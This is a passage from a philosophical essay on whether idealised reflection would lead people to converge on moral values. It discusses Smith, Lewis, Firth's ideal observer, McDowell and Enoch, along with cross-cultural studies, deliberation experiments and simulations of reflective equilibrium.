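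Sobel replies that much of the argument that produced agreement was bad. Speakers got their facts and logic wrong, addressed people who were in no position to object, or persuaded others by means other than the merits of the case. The parties often shared a moral vocabulary too. People who use the words "cruel" and "cowardly" for the same acts already agree about a good deal, and arguing may only help them notice it. Smith needs a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of the facts and good reasoning, and Sobel thinks Smith has not supplied them.

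Smith also shared Derek Parfit's hope that people may come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics. Parfit observed that majorities have only very recently begun to disbelieve openly in God, so non-religious ethics is at an early stage and we cannot yet predict whether such agreement will come. Sobel points out that this hope undermines the historical argument. If religion held moral reasoning back, the agreement people reached on religious grounds, which is a large part of the record, is poor evidence of what well-informed reasoners would think. Parfit's observation makes the disagreements of secular philosophers less discouraging, but it gives us no reason to expect them to end.

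Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes several ways people can come to agree without reasoning well. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their reports of its movement differed widely at first but grew more alike when they had to describe it to a group. The light was stationary, so they were not converging on the truth. Political pressure can also produce agreement, on a larger scale. Non-Muslims under early Islamic rule could avoid a special tax by converting, and tenth-century Danish nobles had diplomatic and financial reasons to become Christian. The converts' descendants grew up with the new norms and held them sincerely.

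Scientists also fear ridicule and want money, but Hassan thinks these motives matter less in science, because scientists who disagree can usually agree on an experiment that would settle the question. People in a moral dispute have no such accepted method for settling it.

Defenders of the historical argument answer that local pressures cannot explain the overall pattern, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated pressures had all pushed opinion the same way. Michael Huemer says that opinion on war, slavery, torture, women's suffrage and many other issues has moved in a liberal direction in almost every country. David Brink adds that when people have changed their minds about practices like slavery after informed reflection, they have nearly always gone from approval to disapproval.

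But a single cause of convergence need not be rational. Shaun Nichols argues that norms are more likely to survive if they fit our emotions. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that equality and compassion appealed to the weak because these values protected them from the strong. Hassan suggests that people might keep extending equality to new areas as they find better ways to get that protection. J. L. Mackie held that moral codes reflect ways of life, so that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. On that view, codes would become more alike as ways of life did.

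Hassan says that the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the argument from history. That is too strong, because the best explanation can have rivals, and Nichols admits that we have too little historical evidence to choose between the many stories about where our norms came from. Still, Smith needs reasoning to have produced most of the agreement, and neither he nor Huemer has shown that it did.

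Hassan argues against moral realism, the view that moral facts are independent of human attitudes. A response-dependent theorist can make more use of Nichols's explanation than a realist can. If norms against cruelty spread because suffering upsets human beings, and if it would still upset them after full reflection, Lewis has some reason to expect human beings to converge on those norms. This would not help Smith, because he requires convergence even from creatures who do not find suffering upsetting.

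### What people must share to understand each other

Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* reconstructs an argument by the American philosopher Donald Davidson that would apply to any creature whose thoughts we can interpret, human or not. Suppose you live among people whose language nobody has translated. You learn what a woman means by a word by noticing what is happening around her when she uses it. This works only if you assume that she mostly believes what you would believe in her place. If she might be wrong about everything, the word she shouts when it rains could mean anything. You must also assume that her beliefs are fairly consistent and that she acts on them to get what she wants. Davidson calls these assumptions the principle of charity.

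Davidson applies the principle of charity to desires as well as beliefs. If a woman runs indoors when it rains, you can make sense of this by supposing that she wants to stay dry, as you would. If you could not suppose that she wanted any of the things you want, you could not work out what she was doing. So people can disagree about some values only if they share many others. Davidson concludes that "enlightened" values, the ones people would have if they had all the non-evaluative facts straight, should converge, at least on basic matters.

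Lewis considered an account of this kind and thought it "too good to be true". Lillehammer grants Davidson's theory of the mind but finds that the values we must share to understand each other are mostly formal, such as consistency and taking the means to one's ends. Davidson himself says that fairness, justice and social welfare are far from this core. Ridge and Valley people can easily interpret each other without agreeing about insults, since they share many beliefs and both want food, shelter and healthy children.

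Davidson sometimes argues that two people are discussing the same question only if they share criteria for answering it, so if they give different answers, at least one must be ignorant or confused. Lillehammer replies that the criteria may themselves be evaluative. For example, whether to pay someone a compliment may depend on whether it would do him good, and knowing all the non-evaluative facts may not settle that. People may also extend a concept to new cases in different but equally reasonable ways. And they may dispute the criteria, as liberals and libertarians do when they argue about justice. Even if liberals and libertarians have different concepts of justice, they would still have to decide which concept should guide their laws.

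Even very odd desires can pass Davidson's test. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote of someone who wants a saucer of mud for no further reason. Lillehammer thinks we might be able to interpret such a person, provided the rest of his attitudes made sense. The same should be true of the man who cares only about how many spoons he owns, if he has ordinary beliefs and is sensible about how to get spoons. He is a harder case, though, because he has no other concerns we could recognise.

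Interpreting people charitably can also remove a contradiction between their moral views without making their desires converge. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) proposes interpreting each moral community so that most of its moral beliefs are true. An Aztec who says it is permissible to cut out a sacrificial victim's heart may then be right, and so may an ancient Egyptian who says the heart must stay in the body, because they have different concepts of permissibility. Dogramaci offers this as a defence of moral realism, since neither concept refers to a community's attitudes. But the Aztec and the Egyptian still want different things done with the heart.

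### Coherent people with terrible values

Gilbert Harman's successful criminal, who sees no reason not to harm people outside his organisation, is a possible counterexample to Smith's requirement. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* explains that he has not overlooked any argument or evidence and is neither irrational nor weak-willed. If such a person is possible, then on Smith's analysis it is not wrong to rob outsiders, because not all fully rational people would want to refrain.

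Smith's answer in *The Moral Problem* was that the criminal is arrogant. Nearly everyone disagrees with him about what there is reason to do, and he sticks to his opinion though he has no better access to the answer than they do. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate, because we can imagine a humbler criminal who listens to his critics, rechecks his reasoning and admits that he may have made a mistake, but does not find one and still wants to rob people. When others disagree with me about the distance to the moon, I should doubt my answer, because we are all trying to find the same distance. The criminal should treat disagreement in the same way only if there is something that all rational people would want, and Smith cannot assume this because it is what he is trying to show.

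Sharon Street discusses an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who loves torturing people and whose attitudes contain no conflict or confusion. She accepts that he has no reason to stop. Dogramaci finds this absurd, and replies that our concept of a reason does not refer to Caligula's attitudes, so our claim that he has a reason to stop is true. If Dogramaci is right, we need not take back our criticism of Caligula. But we would have no argument that could change what he wants, and he could have a different concept that makes his own claims about torture true too.

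A more promising reply is that these characters seem coherent only because philosophers describe them so briefly. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mild pain on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's remark that if he minds the operation once Tuesday comes, he will be at war with himself. All week he will plot to make sure the operation happens, and on Tuesday he will try to escape it. He then looks much less coherent than he did at first.

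Caligula does not have this problem, since he can enjoy torturing people every day of the week and plan for it. His cruelty might conflict with something else, such as love for his sister, but a philosopher can stipulate that he loves nobody. This does not prove that he is possible. A description of a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number can also sound coherent to someone who doesn't know Euclid's proof that there is no such number. Philosophers do not generally accept any comparable proof that Caligula is impossible, so for now it is reasonable to think that he could exist.

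### Comparing cultures

Fieldwork can at least show how much real people disagree. Richard Brandt, whose test for desires involved vivid and repeated exposure to the facts, also studied the Hopi people of Arizona and published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans, and did not think different factual beliefs could explain them. In his best-known example, Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would account for this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, but found none.

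Michele Moody-Adams objected that it is very hard to establish that two peoples understand a practice in the same way and differ only in how they judge it. An outsider might easily miss a belief that nobody thinks to mention. Even if Brandt missed nothing, he was comparing people's existing attitudes, which might have changed if the Hopi and their critics had thought about animals together for a year.

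Research on honour in the American South includes experiments as well as history. In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues report experiments in which a stranger bumped into male students in a corridor at the University of Michigan and swore at them. In one experiment, with 173 students, they took saliva samples before and after the incident to measure the stress hormone cortisol.

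| Students | Rise in cortisol if insulted | Rise in cortisol if not insulted |
|---|---|---|
| Southerners | 79% | 42% |
| Northerners | 33% | 39% |

The insult clearly affected the southerners more. But a student's cortisol level a few minutes after an insult is weak evidence of how he would judge it on full reflection. He might later decide that he should have laughed it off.

Doris, Plakias and Stich think that the disagreement about honour might survive ideal conditions, because neither side seems to lack relevant facts or be obviously biased. But Brink would count the lack of systematic reflection as a shortcoming in itself.

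The Encyclopedia points out that philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming. Until we know which conditions are ideal, we cannot count the disagreements that would survive them. For example, many philosophers think emotion distorts moral judgement. If they are right, we should discount the southerners' anger. But emotions sometimes help people to think, and perhaps anger is how a person recognises that someone has wronged him. In that case, the northerners may be failing to recognise a wrong.

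More recent studies have found similarities between cultures as well as differences. In *Mayan Morality* (2010), Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to rural Mayan people in Mexico. The participants thought it worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, as people in large industrial societies do. But they did not share those societies' view that causing harm by acting is worse than causing it by failing to act. A less rural and better educated Mayan group did hold that view. Perhaps education had helped this group to see a difference that matters, or perhaps they had merely picked up the habits of another culture. We cannot tell from the study which is true, and the same doubt arises whenever education makes people's moral views more alike.

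*Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (H. Clark Barrett and colleagues, 2016) compared moral judgments in ten populations. People in Los Angeles judged a harmful act much more harshly if the person had done it on purpose. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, intent made little difference. So cultures can disagree about which features of an act matter, as well as about particular acts.

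### Before and after discussion

Studies that ask the same people for their views before and after a discussion come closer to testing what reflection does. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, describes a study of about sixty people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups, each drawn from a single city. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together in their views but moved the two cities further apart. If Ridge people and Valley people each reflected only among themselves, they might well move further apart too.

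Mixed groups can have the opposite effect. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) describes a long weekend in Texas where more than 500 American voters, chosen to represent the country, read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, including immigration, while a control group that stayed home changed much less.

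Neither study isolates moral views, because people's opinions about immigration depend partly on what they think its effects are. The participants in Texas may have agreed more because they had learned the same facts, which ideal conditions are supposed to provide. They may also have agreed more because they had grown to like one another. The two studies do show that the effect of a discussion depends heavily on who takes part, and Lewis does not specify in his formula whom we should reflect with.

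There is also evidence that trained people, just like the woman who met the widow and the shamed man, are affected by the order in which they consider things. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced their answers about as much as it did other academics' answers, even when the researchers asked them to think carefully first, and specialists in ethics were no less affected. An ideal agent might be immune to this influence, but these results give no reason to think that studying ethics brings people closer to immunity.

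### How philosophers divide

Some theorists give special weight to disagreements among philosophers, who know one another's arguments and have spent years thinking about them. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered. Some questions concern a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path.

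| Question | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Should one divert the trolley? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should one push the man? | Yes 22%, no 56% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | Yes 18%, no 75% |
| Which general theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |

Philosophers agree much more about capital punishment than about the theories meant to explain right and wrong. The Encyclopedia cites research by Boespflug that also finds clear majorities in several debates in applied ethics. A realist might say that the general theories are harder to assess. It is also possible that philosophers oppose the death penalty because of their shared politics and education, in which case their agreement is no more impressive than agreement within a single culture.

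A large majority is not enough for Smith, because convergence fails if even one of the 18 per cent would keep their view under ideal conditions. The survey cannot show whether any of them would, but it does show that philosophers often disagree even after a career in the subject.

### Simulating reflective equilibrium

Real people bring their upbringing and their friends with them when they reflect. A computer model can leave these out and show how much agreement comes from the method alone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model of an agent who adjusts judgements and principles to each other. The agent considers a fixed set of sentences, some of which imply or contradict others. She has a set of commitments *C*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory *T*, which is a set of principles. The model gives every combination of commitments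 and theory a score:

*Z = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness*

Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness measures how many of the agent's initial commitments she has kept. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The agent first chooses the theory that scores highest with her present commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and her theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else.

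Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example based on the trolley problem. An agent begins with the judgements that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, that a bystander may divert the trolley, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one implies the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts the principle and stops believing that the bystander may divert the trolley. She is then in full equilibrium, but only a small minority of philosophers share her position.

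The process usually works well for a single agent. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random starting points with one set of sentences and arguments. The agent reached the highest possible score in 95 per cent of cases, and in 75 per cent of those cases it was in full equilibrium. But the result was not always unique. In one example, an agent starts with five commitments and can choose between two principles, each of which implies three of the commitments and contradicts one. The principles are incompatible and score equally well, so the program picks one at random. This is a precise instance of Hubin's suspicion that someone could systematise the same starting attitudes in two equally good ways.

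Freivogel tested whether different agents converge by generating 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and giving two agents different random commitments for each set. Of the 26,000 agents, 13,621 could reach at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these (77 per cent) could reach only one. In 2,444 pairs, both agents could reach exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27 per cent) both reached the same one.

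Agents who did not end up with the same views often became easier to reconcile. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Only 7 per cent of pairs were compatible at the start, but 31 per cent were at the end. Reflection also created some conflicts, since 17 per cent of the pairs that began as compatible ended as incompatible. The results depended on the weights:

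| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Same equilibrium, if each agent has only one | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

Agents agree more when they care about having a simple and powerful theory, and less when they want to keep their original judgements. Freivogel thinks this is because few theories are both simple and powerful, so agents who want one have few to choose from. So the amount of agreement we should expect from ideal reflection depends partly on how much an ideal agent would value simplicity. Hills saw nothing irrational in loving three breeds of dog and no others, and so would presumably not give simplicity much weight.

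Freivogel also tried every possible starting point. An agent can accept, reject or ignore each of seven sentences, which gives 3<sup>7</sup> − 1 = 2,186 starting points, excluding the agent with no views. He did this for 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, and these reached only 22 different equilibria. He concludes that reflective equilibrium does not allow "anything goes", and in one sense he is right, since the method eliminates most combinations of views. But in all 30 cases, every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in at least one other, so the agents in equilibrium never all agreed on any sentence. If we treat the sentences as claims about value and require unanimity, as Smith does, the model contains no values.

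That result does not apply directly to people. The sentences in the simulations have no content, so none of them could be as compelling as "pain is bad". The agents never meet, and Freivogel suggests that they might revise their views further if they learned that others had reached different ones. The simulations also use only seven sentences, and he expects that a realistic topic, with a hundred or more, would make it even harder for agents to reach the same equilibrium. In one respect the simulations make agreement easier, because both agents in a pair accept the same arguments and give the same weight to simplicity. The Ridge and the Valley might differ about those too.

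A different model gives a similar result. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) models an agent who considers cases one at a time, as philosophers often do. Each case is a list of features that are present or absent, such as YYNY. A rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When the agent's intuition about a case conflicts with her rule, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change the rule's central case or its limit. With five features there are 128 possible non-trivial rules, so two agents who arrived at rules by chance would have the same one less than 1 per cent of the time.

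Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every agent always reaches an equilibrium. They then gave groups of ten agents more and more in common, including the same initial rule, the same intuitions and the same habits for dealing with conflicts. The groups still rarely reached a single shared equilibrium. Two agents with the same starting point can diverge the first time one ignores an intuition and the other changes her rule, even though both are following the method correctly.

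They conclude that real communities that reach a shared equilibrium probably do so because their members influence one another. That influence might consist of good arguments that no one would have thought of alone. It might also resemble the influence in Sherif's dark-room experiment, where people came to agree about the movement of a stationary light.

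## Whether the idealisation assumes the agreement it should produce

A programmer could make Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents agree by adding a rule that an agent has reflected properly only if it ends with YYNY as its central case, and then deleting every agent that breaks the rule. The remaining agents would share a central case, but nobody would learn anything about reflection from them. Philosophers can do the same thing less obviously if they require ideal people to be "reasonable", "unbiased" or "sensitive", and then decide who has these qualities partly by looking at what people value.

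A procedural specification describes how ideal people reflect and leaves open which values they reach. A substantive specification counts their reflection as correct only if it reaches certain values. Let *P(a)* mean that agent *a* has followed some procedure, such as learning the facts and making her views coherent, and let *V(a, x)* mean that she ends up valuing *x*. Then:

*Procedural convergence on x: ∀a (P(a) → V(a, x))*

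*Substantive convergence on x: ∀a ((P(a) ∧ V(a, x)) → V(a, x))*

The first formula means that everyone who follows the procedure ends up valuing *x*, which may be false. The second restricts this claim to those who follow the procedure and end up valuing *x*, so it is true whatever *x* is.

The theorist therefore faces a dilemma. If the specification is procedural, the Ridge and the Valley may both satisfy it and still disagree. If it is substantive, agreement is guaranteed, but each community can guarantee agreement on its own values by writing them into the specification.

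But agreement can follow from a definition without being trivial. Euclid proved from the definition of a prime number that there is no largest one, and this was a discovery, because people can tell that 7 is prime without knowing how many primes there are. Someone might prove, from a description of good reasoning, that all good reasoners value kindness. That agreement would be trivial only if we had to know whether kindness is good before we could tell who is reasoning well.

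### Two requirements on the conditions

Wright sets two requirements that are easy to confuse. The first rules out "whatever it takes" conditions, such as "has whatever sensitivity moral judgement needs". The second rules out conditions that presuppose facts of the kind that the judges' responses are meant to determine. The condition "believes that killing for pleasure is wrong" meets the first requirement because it is definite, but it fails the second because it presupposes a moral fact.

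The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second requirement with shape. To judge the shape of a solid object, a person has to look at it from several sides, so the conditions must include that its shape does not change while she walks round it. That presupposes that the object has a shape independently of her judgement. She can judge an object's colour from a single look, so the conditions for judging colour do not need such a clause.

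People are generally right about what they intend, as long as they are not deceiving themselves. But there is no complete list of the ways to deceive oneself, so "not self-deceived" comes close to meaning "not mistaken". Wright proposes to presume that people are not deceiving themselves until there is evidence that they are, such as when a man says he intends to take up running but never buys shoes or leaves the house.

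Treating moral suitability in the same way, by presuming that everyone is a suitable judge until something counts against it, would not produce agreement between the Ridge philosopher and the Valley philosopher. Both live by what they say, so the presumption would stand for both. To defeat it for only one of them, we would have to treat her approval of retaliation as evidence that she is unsuitable.

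Colour is a much easier case than reasons for action. According to Lillehammer (2000), in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, we can choose the conditions for colour to suit our purposes. We want colour words that most people can use, so we let people with ordinary eyesight set the standard, not the few who can see finer differences. This choice does not assume that any particular thing is red. The conditions for reasons for action, however, are meant to determine which purposes are worth having. If we choose these conditions to serve certain purposes, we have already assumed that those purposes are worth serving.

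### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth's article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) is the best-known attempt to describe an ideal judge without assuming the verdicts. On his account, roughly, an act is right if and only if any ideal observer would approve of it. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) stresses that on such theories the observer's approval makes the act right, rather than detecting a rightness the act already had. To find the observer's traits, Firth asked which procedures we regard as rational for deciding moral questions.

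| Trait | What it requires | What a critic may think it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Knowing every non-moral fact | Little, since moral facts are not included |
| Omnipercipience | Imagining all these facts as vividly as if one were perceiving them | That vivid imagination improves moral judgement |
| Disinterestedness | Having no special concern for particular people or things as such | That the impartial point of view is the moral one |
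| Dispassionateness | Having no emotions, such as jealousy or personal hatred, towards particular people as such | That these emotions distort moral judgement |
| Consistency | Always reacting to the same act in the same way | Little |
| Normality | Being otherwise like a normal human being | That human responses set the standard, and not Martian ones |

A disinterested observer can still approve of parents who put their own children first, as long as he approves of it in all parents alike. But some people think that only someone who loves a family can see what it owes its members, and to them, requiring the observer to be disinterested already assumes a controversial moral claim. Firth could reply that we do not let a judge try his own brother. That is a good rule for courts, but a family deciding whether to take in a disgraced brother would not normally leave the decision to a stranger.

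Dispassion matters more to the dispute between the Ridge and the Valley. Firth's observer can be indignant about insults in general but cannot resent the man who delivered this one. If Ridge people approve of retaliation only when they share the victim's resentment, the observer cannot approve as they do, and requiring dispassion settles the question against them. The two communities would also disagree about whether resentment distorts moral judgement or helps it, so dispassion is not a neutral condition here, even though it is defined without reference to retaliation.

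"Normal" can mean either usual, or healthy and decent. If it means usual, the observer has whatever responses are common among human beings, and both Ridge people and Valley people may be common enough to qualify. If it means decent, we need to know what decency requires before we can say who is normal.

Firth tried to keep the ideal observer's traits free of moral content. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes his explanation of why the observer need not be loving or compassionate. A compassionate man may be a better person, but Firth thought that compassion is valuable to a judge, "considered solely as a judge", only because it is closely connected with knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has.

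### Brandt's objection

Richard Brandt, who had recently published his study of the Hopi, objected in 1955 that two observers might have all of Firth's traits and still react differently to the same act. His fieldwork suggests an example in which one observer has a Hopi upbringing and the other a white American one. Both know exactly what a captured bird feels when children play roughly with it. Neither owns the bird or dislikes the children, and each reacts consistently. One might still disapprove and the other not, because nothing on Firth's list removes the effects of upbringing.

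Firth calls an analysis relativist if it contains a word like "I" or "our", whose reference changes with the speaker, and absolutist if it doesn't. "Any ideal observer" contains no such word, so two speakers who use the phrase are talking about the same observers. If those observers disagree about the birds, it is false that all of them would approve and false that all of them would disapprove. The Hopi adult who calls the game right and the critic who calls it wrong would then both be mistaken. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can account for genuine disagreement because it is both absolutist and dispositional.

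This answers the charge of relativism as Firth defines it. But nothing that ideal observers disagree about is then right or wrong, and Lewis's formula has the same problem when "we" means everyone and agreement has to be unanimous. Firth could avoid this by adding traits until the observers agreed, but he would need a reason for each trait other than the agreement it produced.

### Benevolent and virtuous observers

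Campbell gives the observer fewer traits than Firth does but includes benevolence, which Firth left out. His observer is properly informed, rational, benevolent and otherwise "minimal". It is benevolent in that it cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake, and minimal in that it has the simplest psychology that allows it to have the other traits. A minimal observer has no upbringing, no sense of honour and no views about games with birds, so two such observers could not differ in the way Brandt feared.

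Observers like this would probably agree about much, but mainly because they care about only one thing. Campbell concludes that welfare is the only essential moral value and defends a form of utilitarianism. He also accepts what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, on which a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. A Ridge philosopher could design an observer that is informed, rational and honourable but otherwise minimal, and it would approve of answering insults as reliably as Campbell's approves of welfare.

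Campbell argues openly for benevolence, and presents his theory as a proposal for improving our moral concepts rather than an analysis of the ones we have. If his argument for benevolence is good, it already gives us a reason to care about welfare, and the agreement of observers he has defined as benevolent adds nothing to that reason.

*On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* considers an omniscient, virtuous observer, and acknowledges that this idealisation would need an independent account of the virtues. It suggests that we can predict what such an observer would approve of by looking at admirable people, such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and spent her life helping the poor. Day did not treat the movements of distant comets as morally relevant, so we can assume that a virtuous observer would not either.

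Most of us would trust Day's judgement about poverty, and trusting her may be a sensible way to find out what is right. But we choose her as a model because we already admire what she cared about. People on the Ridge might choose a man who never let an insult pass, and would then predict that a virtuous observer would approve of retaliation.

### Responses that things merit

McDowell holds that valuable things merit our responses and do not merely elicit them, which puts the evaluative notion into the response itself. On this view, something is wrong if it deserves people's anger. That it would make them angry after reflection is not enough, because their anger might be unjustified.

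As Koons notes, accounts of this kind do not threaten to lead to relativism. Slavery merited outrage even when most people were incapable of feeling it. Similarly, if retaliation does not merit approval, Ridge people are wrong to approve of it, however many of them there are and however well informed and coherent they are.

McDowell accepts that someone may, through no fault of her own, fail to see that a good argument is good, so the person who is right may not always win the argument. He thinks that relativism about a subject means giving up the idea that claims about it can be true without qualification, and that the existence of people we cannot persuade gives us no reason to do that. "The truth I defend is truth", he writes, as opposed to what is true for one group and not for another.

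On this account, everyone who responds to retaliation as it merits will agree about it, but only in the sense that everyone who adds up a bill correctly will get the same total. To identify the people who respond as it merits, we have to know whether retaliation merits approval, which is what the two communities dispute. McDowell can accept this, because he does not claim to define value in non-evaluative terms. His account allows one community to be right, but gives neither a new way to find out which.

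Koons adds that relativism might return if different communities had sets of reasons that nobody could rationally compare. A Ridge philosopher might show that a blow merits approval, given one set of reasons, and a Valley philosopher that it does not, given another. If no further reason favoured one set over the other, it would be unclear what the blow merited without qualification.

Another problem is which response a wrong act merits. Koons describes a Tibetan monk who survived when Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in his monastery. The monk said he was deeply sad, less for his dead companions than for the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people would be angry or bitter, and none of these reactions seems inappropriate. Koons infers that something other than emotion determines what is wrong, and that people with different temperaments and histories react to it differently. A defender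 of merited responses could say that the killing merits the judgement that it was wrong. That covers both the monk and the angry people, but it adds hardly anything to the claim that the killing was wrong.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith could not rely on merit, because he wanted to explain desirability in naturalistic terms and to show that ideal agents would agree. His 1994 argument for convergence depended on his view that rational people tend to want what they judge desirable. If moral argument led ideal reasoners to the same beliefs about what is desirable, their desires would match too.

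In 2024 Smith said that this argument faced a serious problem, citing a 2010 paper on reflective equilibrium by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. Kelly and McGrath imagine someone who begins with the confident judgement that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He might adjust his other judgements and principles to this one without making any mistake in applying the method. His final view would be coherent, but no more credible than the judgement he started with. If we required people to start only from credible judgements, we would have to separate the sensible moral views from the crazy ones before reflection began, and the method would contribute much less than its defenders suppose.

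Smith calls this the "garbage-in, garbage-out" problem and applies it to two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Their names play on those of Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that right and wrong depend on which principles people could justify to one another.

1. Shinger and Shcanlon are both excellent philosophers. Each tries to reach reflective equilibrium, and takes the other's premises into account.
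2. Each finds grounds for rejecting the other's premises. These grounds satisfy the person who gives them but not the other.
3. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. Neither regards the other as equally good at judging such questions, so neither takes the disagreement as a reason for doubt.
4. If all ideal reasoners converge, at least one of these two is not ideal. The natural explanation is that one of them argued from a premise that was not credible.
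5. To say which of them did so, we need to know which premises are credible. The obvious answer is that credible premises are those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable.

Smith cannot give this answer, because on his theory what is desirable is whatever all ideal reasoners would desire. He would need the credible premises to identify the ideal reasoners, but he could not identify those premises without already knowing what is desirable. Utilitarians can avoid this circularity by saying that only happiness is desirable, but they would then be assuming that Shinger is right.

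In *The Moral Problem*, Smith tried to avoid circularity by excluding people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits he never showed how to identify either fault without presupposing which values ideal reasoners would reach.

It is hard to see how he could have done so. If arrogance is keeping an opinion that nearly everyone else rejects, although they know as much as you do, then the only abolitionist in a town of slave owners is arrogant. If group-think is holding an opinion because the people around you hold it, then many of us were guilty of it when we first came to believe that torture is wrong. To say that the abolitionist's neighbours have these faults and she does not, we would have to add that she had good reasons for her opinion and they did not, which they would deny.

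Smith concludes that his attempt to show that anything is desirable failed, and he is not surprised that some readers took his book to support an error theory about morality. He now tries to derive convergence from the nature of agency. McGrath argues that one can believe in moral facts without expecting people to converge on them. Smith accepts that such views exist but thinks that moral facts hidden even from ideal reasoners could not serve their purpose, which is to let everyone get along by freely doing what they have reason to do.

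The argument removes Smith's original reason for thinking that Shinger or Shcanlon must have made a mistake. It doesn't prove that they would still disagree if both were ideal, because one of them may have made an ordinary mistake that neither has noticed.

### Enoch's question

David Enoch raised a more general challenge in "Why Idealize?" (2005). Sobel explains it with Enoch's example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because there is a correct time and a watch in good condition is more likely to show it. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". You would have no reason to change the battery, or at least not this reason.

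In the same way, it makes sense to consult calm and well-informed judges if they are better at detecting what is good. But if their responses *make* things good, it is unclear why theirs should count and not those of tired, ignorant people. Enoch thinks that response-dependent theorists begin with people's actual responses, find that these give absurd results, and then idealise to avoid them. He considers this ad hoc, because anyone can make a theory fit our opinions about what is good by adjusting it enough.

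Lewis had a better reason for idealising. When we are unsure whether something is good, we try to imagine it more fully, and his theory reflects this practice. Enoch replies that the practice makes most sense if we believe we are finding out about a value that is already there. Many people who think hard about cruelty probably do believe this, though perhaps people choosing a holiday do not.

Lillehammer had already asked what gives ideal conditions their authority. Suppose a theorist says that full information has authority because fully informed people would endorse it. That is circular, since their endorsement counts only if full information already has authority. If he appeals to people in some other condition, we can ask the same question about that condition, and so on without end. If he says instead that full information is what reason requires, whatever anyone thinks, then he accepts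 at least one normative fact that does not depend on anyone's responses.

Lillehammer takes this as a reason to be a realist, since a realist can say that good conditions are those that lead people to value what is worth valuing. The last option is more attractive for someone who mainly wants to avoid relativism. A theorist could accept one independent requirement of reason, such as the requirement to be informed, and still let responses determine everything else. Lewis would dislike this, because he wanted to reduce value to psychology, but accepting such a requirement would not assume any answer to the question about insults.

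### What Sobel's reply supports

Sobel answers Enoch by appealing to what desires are about. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would make her miserable. In a sense she does not want *this* marriage, because she wants the happy one she falsely imagines. Informing her turns her desire towards the marriage as it would really be. The purpose is to correct her picture of the marriage, which does not require deciding beforehand whether she ought to marry him.

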